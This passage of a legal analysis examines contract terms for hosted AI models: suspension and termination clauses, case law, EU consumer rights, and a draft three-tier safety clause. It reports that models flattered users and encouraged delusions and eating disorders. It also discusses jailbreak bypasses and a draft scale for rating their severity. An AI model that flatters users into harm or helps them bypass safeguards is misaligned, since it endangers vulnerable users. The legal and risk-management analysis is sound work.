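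The agreement's refund rule for infringement claims also suggests that the drafters did not think section 11.3 through. If OpenAI ends the agreement because a third party claims that the services infringe its rights, OpenAI must refund prepaid amounts for unused services. Yet section 11.3, read literally, would make the customer pay the rest of its commitment at once. Nobody can have intended that, so an arbitrator has a reason not to apply the sentence literally in other cases.

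The customer could also argue that the charge is a penalty. California courts refuse to enforce a sum payable on breach if it bears no reasonable relationship to the loss the parties could have expected. OpenAI saves computing power when a customer leaves, so it loses less than the full price. But a customer that uses a contractual right to leave has not breached the contract, and OpenAI would describe the $700,000 as the agreed price, not as compensation for a breach.

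None of these arguments is certain to succeed, so a customer should assume it may owe the full $700,000 and use the arguments to negotiate a smaller amount.

A customer would be in a stronger position if it could show that the update was itself a material breach, for example because the services no longer matched their documentation. Ending the agreement for an uncured breach is plainly "for cause". But OpenAI has thirty days to cure a breach after written notice, while the right to leave over an update lapses after five business days. A customer that waits to see whether OpenAI fixes the fault therefore loses the right to leave over the update, which is the easier one to use. It would do better to send both the breach notice and the notice that it is leaving over the update in the first week, and to state that it is leaving for cause.

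The liability limits favour OpenAI in this dispute too. The cap doesn't apply to the customer's payment obligations, so OpenAI could claim all $700,000, while the customer's claim for breach would be capped at the $500,000 it had paid.

A customer's rights to leave and recover money depend on which version of the terms applies. OpenAI's older business terms let customers without a fixed term leave at any time by deleting their account, and did not make unpaid commitments due on termination. The version OpenAI agreed for federal buyers in April 2026 does not make them due either, and it adds a pro rata refund if OpenAI discontinues a service the agency has contracted for. Federal purchasing rules probably explain both the omission and the refund, so neither is strong evidence about the general 2026 version. The passages ConductAtlas quotes from the general version keep the right to leave and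 the rule that fees are non-refundable, but they do not show what happens to an unpaid commitment.

Some customers may still be covered by the 2025 text, under which later updates do not apply to order forms that both sides signed before OpenAI announced the update, unless the law requires the change or the customer starts using a newly launched service. A two-year order signed in the summer of 2025 could therefore remain subject to section 11.3 until the summer of 2027.

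Leaving Anthropic is simpler because its standard terms let a customer end the agreement at any time by giving notice. Those terms contain no minimum commitment, though a large customer may have agreed to one separately.

### Good faith and illusory promises

California law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, which forbids either side from depriving the other of the benefits of the deal. A customer could invoke it against a provider that unfairly uses a broad power to change the service. But the duty is weak when the contract expressly grants the power. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon* (1992), a tenant asked its landlord for permission to sublet, and the landlord used a clause in the lease to end it and keep the profit. The California Supreme Court found no bad faith, because the lease expressly allowed this.

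A later case is more favorable to customers. In *Locke v. Warner Bros.* (1997), the film studio had paid the director Sondra Locke under a deal that let it turn down her projects. She presented evidence that the studio had decided in advance never to make a film with her. A California appeal court held that the studio could reject proposals it disliked but had to judge them honestly, and allowed her claim to go to trial.

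By the same reasoning, a provider that suspends a customer because of a danger must actually believe the danger exists. This requirement helps customers most where the contract ties the power to suspend to a reason, as Anthropic's suspension clause does. A customer with evidence that cost was the real motive could argue that Anthropic never believed in the risk it cited, though Anthropic might then rely on its cost trigger. The argument is much weaker against OpenAI if the company relies on its power to update the services, because that power does not depend on any reason.

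A promise is illusory, and therefore not binding, if the person making it remains free to do nothing. A customer might argue that a provider that can withdraw every model at will has promised nothing. Courts seldom accept this argument because they can usually find some real obligation, such as Anthropic's thirty days' notice of termination or OpenAI's warranty. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a record company had reserved the right not to sell Tom Waits's recordings. A California appeal court upheld that right because the company had already made a guaranteed payment, so its promise was not illusory.

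Winning on this ground would also limit what a customer could recover. If the provider's promise was illusory, there was no binding contract. The customer in the earlier example might then not owe the $700,000, but the insurer could not claim damages for losing the model, because the provider was never bound to supply it.

European business customers can expect even less from good faith, because Irish law recognises no general duty of good faith in commercial contracts.

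### UK control of standard terms

Under section 3 of the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that deals on its own written standard terms cannot use them to claim a right to give a performance "substantially different from that which was reasonably expected", or none at all, unless the term is reasonable. The business must prove that it is. Courts consider, among other things, the two sides' bargaining power and whether the customer knew about the term.

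In *Timeload v. British Telecommunications* (1995), BT tried to use a one-month termination clause to take back a freephone number that a customer had built its business around. The Court of Appeal kept the number in service until trial because the customer had an arguable case that section 3 applied. A hosted model is similar in some ways, since the customer builds a product around something that the provider controls and can take away under its standard terms.

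A provider has a good defence to a challenge if it told customers to expect change. A business that calls an alias can hardly expect the model to stay the same. A business that pinned a snapshot with a published retirement date can more reasonably claim that it expected to keep that snapshot until then, although the provider warns on the same page that safety concerns may shorten the period. A court would also be more likely to find a provider's power to change or suspend a model reasonable if it covered only urgent dangers rather than every kind of change.

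The Act will rarely help a British business that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, however, because both contracts choose Irish law. The Act overrides a choice of foreign law that a party imposed wholly or mainly to evade it, but both companies use Irish law for the whole European Economic Area, which suggests another motive. The Act matters more in contracts between British firms. If an insurer in Leeds buys a claims tool from a London software company under English law, the insurer can challenge the software company's right to swap the model, and the software company may be unable to pass the cost on to the American provider.

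### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington considered a hosting company's suspension clause. Parler, a social network, ran its app and website on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account late the next day, saying that Parler could not comply with the terms of service and posed "a very real risk to public safety". Parler went offline on the night of 10 January and sued the next day. On 21 January, the court refused to order AWS to restore the service.

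Parler relied on a clause that gave it thirty days to cure a material breach. The next clause defeated that argument, according to the order reproduced in FindLaw's *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc*. It let AWS terminate immediately upon notice whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend "any portion or all" of the service if it determined that the customer was in breach. Parler did not deny the breach and admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

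A customer seeking an order of this kind must show four things: that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of fairness favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Parler did not persuade the judge on any of them. It said the suspension could put it out of business, but admitted that damages could compensate for much of the harm. The judge rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content.

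The ruling helps providers most when a customer has misused a model. A court may enforce an immediate right to suspend as written, even when another clause in the contract gives the customer time to fix a breach, and it will take public safety seriously. But the judge decided only whether to restore the service while the case continued, before either side had obtained the other's documents. The judge expressly did not dismiss Parler's claims. Parler dropped the federal case in March 2021 and sued again in a state court, so the federal court never made a final decision on the clause.

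The Parler case is a poor guide to disputes over a fault in the model itself. AWS objected to what Parler's users had written, and the breach was not in dispute. An insurer that uses a model only to extract dates from forms might lose access because the model encourages self-harm in long conversations. The insurer has broken no rule, and restoring its access would not put anyone at risk, so it would have a stronger case than Parler on the merits and on the public interest. Its weak point would be irreparable harm, since it could probably move to another model within weeks and calculate the cost in money.

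A liability cap may help the insurer here, because damages will not repair the harm if the contract excludes most of its losses. The English Court of Appeal accepted a version of this argument in *AB v. CD* (2014), which concerned a licence to market an online trading platform. The contract excluded lost profits and limited other damages, and the court kept the licence in force until arbitrators could decide the dispute. The judge in Parler's case did not consider this argument, and a Californian court need not follow an English one.

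### Consumers in the European Union

People who pay for an AI service for private use have firmer rights in the EU than businesses do. Article 19 of Directive 2019/770, on contracts for digital content and digital services, applies when a company supplies such a service to a consumer over a period of time. The company may change the service beyond what is necessary to keep it in line with the contract and the law only if

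- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it;
- the change costs the consumer nothing extra;
- the company informs the consumer clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer may end the contract free of charge within thirty days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. The consumer does not have this right to end the contract if the company lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and the old version still meets the law's standards. Contract terms cannot remove these rights.

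A subscriber who paid €240 for a year and left after four months because of such a change would get €160 back. The customer in the earlier example has five business days instead of thirty days, and may owe $700,000 if it uses its right.

Article 19 has no safety exception to advance notice, but its conditions do not apply to changes that are necessary to keep the service working as it should. Stopping a chatbot from encouraging delusions would probably qualify as such a change. Removing an old model to save capacity would not, though the company could still do it if its contract gave a valid reason, and the directive's recitals accept important operational reasons. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, a European subscriber could have argued for a right to end the contract. The recitals call for an objective test of harm, so preferring the old model's warm manner might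 not have been enough to establish that right.

The EU directive covers only consumers. It does not protect those in the UK, which left the EU before the directive took effect, but the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to remain of satisfactory quality and match its description after a change. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, while its terms for individuals elsewhere provide for arbitration.

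A company that builds a consumer product on a hosted model may owe its customers more than it can recover from the model's provider. If a provider withdraws the model behind a companionship app, the app's maker owes its European subscribers notice, the right to cancel without charge, and refunds, but its own contract with the provider gives it much less. Article 20 of the directive lets the maker pursue a company further up the supply chain whose act or omission caused the failure. However, it leaves the details to national law, and the provider will invoke its liability cap.

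### Why public rulings are scarce

No well-known court decision settles whether a provider may change or withdraw a hosted model under its standard terms, probably largely because many of these contracts require arbitration. Arbitrators do not usually publish their decisions, so a customer could win a case about a withdrawn snapshot without other customers learning of it.

Many disputes are also too small to be worth bringing. A customer that pays $2,000 a month can recover at most $24,000, less than a contested arbitration may cost, and the ban on class actions stops it from sharing the expense with others. Larger customers have more to gain from settling quietly, particularly if they want to keep buying from the same provider. Delay also makes a ruling less likely, because a customer usually has to replace the model long before anyone can decide its case, unless the suspension ends first,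 as it did with Fable 5.

The first detailed public ruling may come from a contract with the US government. The federal version of OpenAI's agreement sends disputes through the Contract Disputes Act instead of private arbitration, and the boards and courts that hear appeals under that Act publish their decisions. Anthropic's customers could also produce a public ruling by asking a court for an injunction. A federal decision would not fully apply to OpenAI's ordinary customers, whose suspension clause is broader. But both agreements define a Security Emergency in the same words, so a decision on whether a faulty model counts as one would be useful under either.

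## Negotiated clauses for safety changes

Customers recover little after losing a model, so they should try to limit a provider's emergency powers before signing a contract. A workable clause lets the provider stop a dangerous model at once, but requires it to choose a proportionate measure, explain what it did and give up its emergency powers by a set date. Published templates contain parts of such a clause, but most give the provider either too much freedom to act for safety or too little.

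### What published templates offer

Common Paper and Bonterms publish free standard contracts for cloud software. Common Paper's *Cloud Service Agreement* lets a provider suspend a customer that pays late, breaks the usage rules, or uses the product in a way that materially harms the product or others. The Bonterms terms, which Twelve Labs' *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2025) reproduces in full, allow suspension on similar grounds. Like OpenAI's Security Emergencies clause, both contracts base suspension on the customer's conduct, so neither clearly covers a fault in the model.

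Both sets also include a warranty that is more useful to customers, in which the provider promises not to materially reduce the service's overall functionality during the subscription. If the provider breaks that promise and doesn't repair the service within 30 days under Bonterms or 45 days under Common Paper, the customer may leave with a refund. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples paid $240,000 for a year and the provider withdrew the only suitable model after four months. If the insurer complained at once, it would get back about $140,000 under Bonterms and $130,000 under Common Paper.

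The refund is the customer's only remedy for the breach, so the provider knows in advance what a safety withdrawal will cost. The drafters probably had ordinary software in mind, but the remedy suits hosted models fairly well. As with OpenAI's agreement, though, a provider can argue that removing one model leaves the overall service intact. Common Paper's terms also let the provider end the whole agreement immediately, without notice or liability, if it decides that export controls require this.

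The AI add-ons to these contracts do not fill the gap. Common Paper's *AI Addendum* covers training data, ownership of answers and claims by third parties, but not changes to the model. The Bonterms equivalent has a similar focus, according to a summary by git.law (2025).

*Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023), from the UK's Society for Computers and Law, a technology law association, contains rival versions of each clause for suppliers and customers. The supplier's version lets the supplier stop the system with a "circuit-breaker" whenever it reasonably considers this necessary, without owing a refund, and update the system without notice. The customer's version requires the supplier to keep an agreed number of earlier versions of the system and roll back when the customer asks. It also bars updates that reduce the system's features or performance at all, so a stricter safety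 filter that refused a few more harmless requests would arguably breach the contract.

The Society for Computers & Law's later *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) lets either party suspend immediately, with written notice, if the other materially breaches certain clauses. This does not let a supplier suspend because its own model is faulty. But if the authorities find that the system presents a risk, the supplier must tell the customer without unreasonable delay and describe the measures to address it.

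Public bodies in the EU can use the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). These clauses are non-binding, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, and a separate version covers other AI systems. A supplier that has reason to think its system no longer meets the clauses must correct it immediately and inform the buyer. The buyer's staff must be able to halt the system. But the clauses set no notice periods and give the supplier no right to suspend the system for safety.

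The Commission's clauses are also awkward to apply to hosted models. The supplier must repeat its conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the requirements) when it substantially modifies the system. If the company behind the underlying model tightens a filter, the supplier can argue that it has not modified the system.

| Template | When the supplier may suspend | Limits on changes | What the customer gets |
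|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, high-risk version | No express right | Immediate correction; new assessment after a substantial modification by the supplier | Information, audits and a way to halt the system |
| Society for Computers & Law, 2023, supplier's version | When it reasonably considers it necessary, or to obey the law | None | No refund |
| Society for Computers & Law, 2023, customer's version | On the customer's instructions or in agreed circumstances | No loss of features or performance | Rollback on request |
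| Society for Computers & Law, 2024 | Material breach by the customer | Correction under the AI Act | 30 days to remedy a breach before termination |
| Bonterms, as used by Twelve Labs | Late payment, breach of usage rules, harmful use | No material loss of overall functionality | Repair within 30 days, or a refund |
| Common Paper | Late payment, breach of restrictions, harmful use | No material loss of general functionality | Repair within 45 days, or a refund |

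### The parts of a safety clause

National Law Review's *AI Circuit Breakers in Legal Contracts* (2025), an article by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, says ordinary rights to suspend and terminate are unlikely to make clear what each side may do when an AI system misbehaves. It advises the parties to agree on triggers, consequences, repair work, payment during a suspension, conditions for restarting and liability. A contract for a hosted model also needs notice periods that depend on severity, a fallback model and an end date.

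The definition of a safety risk should cover harm from the model's own answers and actions, whoever uses it. It should mention psychological harm, since security clauses tend to omit it. It should exclude cost, capacity and falling use.

The provider should need reasonable grounds to act, not proof, because proof may come only after people have been hurt. A general duty to follow "good industry practice" adds little because, as Lewis Silkin points out in *5 Tips to Help De-Risk Your AI Service Contracts*, what this means for AI is highly debatable and difficult to enforce. A more useful clause would require the provider to write down, within a day, what it saw and which smaller measures it rejected. An arbitrator can use that record to judge whether the provider honestly believed in the danger.

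The duty to choose the narrowest sufficient measure works best if the contract describes the customer's use. If the insurer states in its order form that it uses the model only to extract dates and types of loss, the provider can quickly see that a fault in long emotional conversations doesn't affect that use. The provider can also narrow a filter without removing it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as what it calls a "safety margin", and writes that it can adjust the size of that margin.

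The contract should name a fallback model, and the customer should test it before an emergency. Otherwise an insurer, for example, may discover only after the switch that the replacement writes dates in the wrong order. The contract should also require the provider to label each answer with the model that wrote it.

Restoring service should depend on a test that both sides can check. For example, the provider might have to show that the corrected model blocks a reported technique in 99% of attempts and refuses no more than 1% of a fixed set of the customer's harmless requests. During the suspension, the customer should not pay for a service it can't use, and its minimum commitment should fall in proportion.

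A written report after a safety change lets customers retest the affected parts of their products. The Society for Computers & Law suggests in its drafting notes that the parties consider whether the supplier should report safety problems found by other users. Such reports would help customers a good deal, since a provider often learns of a fault from someone else's product. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant bypasses and to share its new safeguards for independent testing, but it made no similar promise to customers.

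### Rating the danger

A clause with different notice periods for different dangers needs a way to rank them. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many kinds of attack the same technique works for;
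- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller version called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. The scores on the four criteria add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the resulting level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

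Anthropic calls this version of the scale an early draft, so it is still a proposal rather than an agreed industry standard. A contract that uses the scale should attach a copy, because Anthropic expects to revise it.

Adding up scores can give a serious bypass and a trivial one the same total. A bypass that gives experts major help with one attack, but is secret and hard to use, could score 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else, while a trivial bypass could score 1 on each criterion. The power to raise a level fixes this only if the assessor uses it.

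The scale also measures danger against what attackers can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let someone find the flaw then would have been severe, but today it would give attackers nothing new. This approach is reasonable, but it makes a provider's own bypass less severe whenever a competitor releases a less careful model. It also suits Anthropic, whose own tests found that other public models could do everything in the report that led to the Fable 5 suspension, so that bypass would probably rank at or near the bottom. A customer or regulator should want someone other than the provider to check the capability score.

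The criteria do not work for sycophancy, because the scale covers only cyberattacks. A flattering model gives no attacker a new ability, so its capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at CJS-0, even if the model encourages someone to starve. The parties could keep the structure and replace what it measures:

| Criterion for a bypass | Possible counterpart for harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How badly the behaviour can hurt a user |
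| Breadth | How many subjects and kinds of conversation bring it out |
| Ease of weaponization | Whether it appears in ordinary use or only after unusual requests |
| Discoverability | How many people meet it each day |

Discoverability changes the most, because an attacker has to find a bypass, while users of a sycophantic model encounter the fault without looking for it.

### An illustrative three-tier clause

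The following draft shows how the parts fit together. The periods are starting points for negotiation.

1. A safety risk is a credible risk that the model's answers or actions, in anyone's use, will contribute to death, injury, serious psychological harm, unlawful discrimination, or serious damage to property or computer systems. A binding government order counts as a tier 1 risk. Cost, capacity and low use do not count.
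2. If the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that a risk meets the test for a tier, it may change, restrict or suspend the model on that tier's timetable. It must use the narrowest measure that it reasonably believes will control the risk in time.
3. Within 24 hours of its decision, the provider must record its evidence and the smaller measures it rejected.
4. The provider must offer the fallback model named in the order form, unless that model also poses a safety risk.
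5. The customer pays nothing for a service it can't use, and its minimum commitment falls in proportion.
6. The provider must restore the service within two business days after a correction passes the agreed tests. The customer may stay on the fallback model for ten more business days while it runs its own.
7. The provider may extend an emergency measure once, for the same period, if it gives new written reasons. It may then keep the measure only as a permanent change. The customer may leave within 30 days of a permanent change without paying the rest of its commitment.

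| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Serious harm is happening, or likely within 7 days | Serious harm is likely later | Only lesser harm is likely |
| Provider may act | At once | 72 hours after notice | 30 days after notice |
| Notice due | Within 4 hours after acting | 72 hours before | 30 days before |
| Emergency measure ends | After 14 days | After 30 days | Does not apply; the change is permanent |
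| Written report due | First in 5 days, full in 30 | In 30 days | With the notice |

The tier 2 period is 72 hours so that a notice sent on Friday evening still leaves the customer a working day. For bypasses, the parties could assign CJS-4 to tier 1, CJS-3 to tier 2 and the lower levels to tier 3.

The emergency powers end after fourteen days, but the provider can keep a stricter filter after that, because removing it would reopen the loophole. If the filter has made the product useless, the customer can then leave without penalty.

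### A sudden change of personality

Suppose a provider updates the model behind an alias and discovers on Sunday evening that it encourages delusions and eating disorders, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. This is a tier 1 case because serious harm is happening. The provider changes the model's hidden instructions at once, notifies customers within four hours and rolls back the weights on Monday. A companionship app gets an explanation that it can pass on to its users. The rollback returns the insurer, which used the same alias, to a version it has already tested, so it loses nothing.

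But the provider cannot use the clause until it has grounds to act, and the vague unease of OpenAI's testers would not have met the criteria for any tier. The clause also covers only corrections, whereas the harm came from an ordinary update that nobody regarded as a safety change. A duty to investigate a customer's report within 24 hours would shorten the delay, but it would not have prevented the release.

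A provider can also put a fault in the wrong tier by judging it by its rate of harm. If one conversation in 20,000 leads to serious harm, almost any sample will look safe. At 200,000 conversations a day, that rate would seriously harm ten people a day, or 300 during a tier 3 notice period. The clause should therefore say that the tests apply to total harm across all customers.

### A government order

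The clause works fairly well for the first days of an order like the one against Fable 5. Users lost access by about 10 p.m. on 12 June 2026, so notices would have been due by 2 a.m. the next day. A customer that had chosen Claude Opus 4.8 as its fallback could have kept working, because the order did not cover that model. If the insurer had been paying $20,000 a month for Fable 5, its commitment would have fallen by about $12,700 over the 19 days. Anthropic would have had to extend the measure on 26 June and would have restored the model within the second period.

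The clause would protect the customer less under a longer order. No contract can make a provider restore a model that the law forbids, so after 28 days the customer gains only the right to end the contract. The duty to record evidence also achieves little if officials do not share their own evidence. If an order covered all of the provider's models, the fallback would be unavailable too. A customer that can't tolerate this risk needs a tested model from a second company.

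The draft also gives the provider no clear right to comply with some informal requests. The officials' 90-minute demand before the letter was not a binding order, and Anthropic thought the bypass was minor, so this clause would not clearly have allowed it to agree. A provider might then wait for a formal order to avoid breaching its contracts, which would be worse for everyone. The parties could fix this by allowing one precautionary pause of up to 48 hours after a credible warning from a government or an independent expert, with the usual reduction in fees.

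### Providers' objections and customers' replies

Providers object that they run one shared service and can't operate a separate version for each customer. The Society for Computers & Law calls this the "one to many" model and advises both sides to consider the cost of keeping earlier versions. The objection is strong against individual versions because few customers would share the cost of each one. If an old version costs $60,000 a month to run, 600 customers would each pay $100, but six would each pay $10,000. Customers can reply that they need only one earlier version, kept for everyone for a limited time, and that providers already treat accounts approved for security work differently.

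Another objection is that individual notices are expensive and may be impossible in an emergency. But providers already email customers about retirements, and the tier 1 notice comes after the provider has acted. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, Google already gives 30 days' notice before it classes a generally available feature as "Advanced AI", which brings stricter safety terms.

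Some buyers ask for too much notice. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts*, a guide from a contract-software company, includes a sample clause requiring 60 days' notice before a supplier deploys any new AI system that materially affects the service. The clause has no emergency exception, so a supplier that switched to a safer model overnight could be in breach.

Providers also worry that explanations will help attackers. As with advance notice, customers can accept a description of the effects and wait for the technical details until the fix is complete. In a dispute, the provider can show the full record to an independent reviewer.

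Reduced fees could also make providers slower to act. The effect should be small, because the fee reduction matters only to customers with minimum commitments. Liability for customers' lost profits would deter providers far more, and the draft does not include it.

### What large buyers have obtained

The federal version of OpenAI's agreement is the clearest public example of a large buyer's terms. It sets a time limit on suspensions, requires consent to material reductions and provides a refund for discontinued services. Most companies can't expect the same. Private companies seldom publish what they negotiate, so it is hard to know whether any has obtained reduced fees during a safety suspension or notice that varies with severity.

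Customers can get some useful terms without a government's bargaining power. Twelve Labs, an AI company, includes the Bonterms warranty and refund in its standard terms for enterprise customers. Google's addendum applies "unless otherwise agreed in writing", so a customer can at least ask for different terms. A smaller customer will probably do best to ask for a named fallback model, a report after each emergency, and the right to leave without paying the rest of a commitment, because these terms place little burden on the provider.
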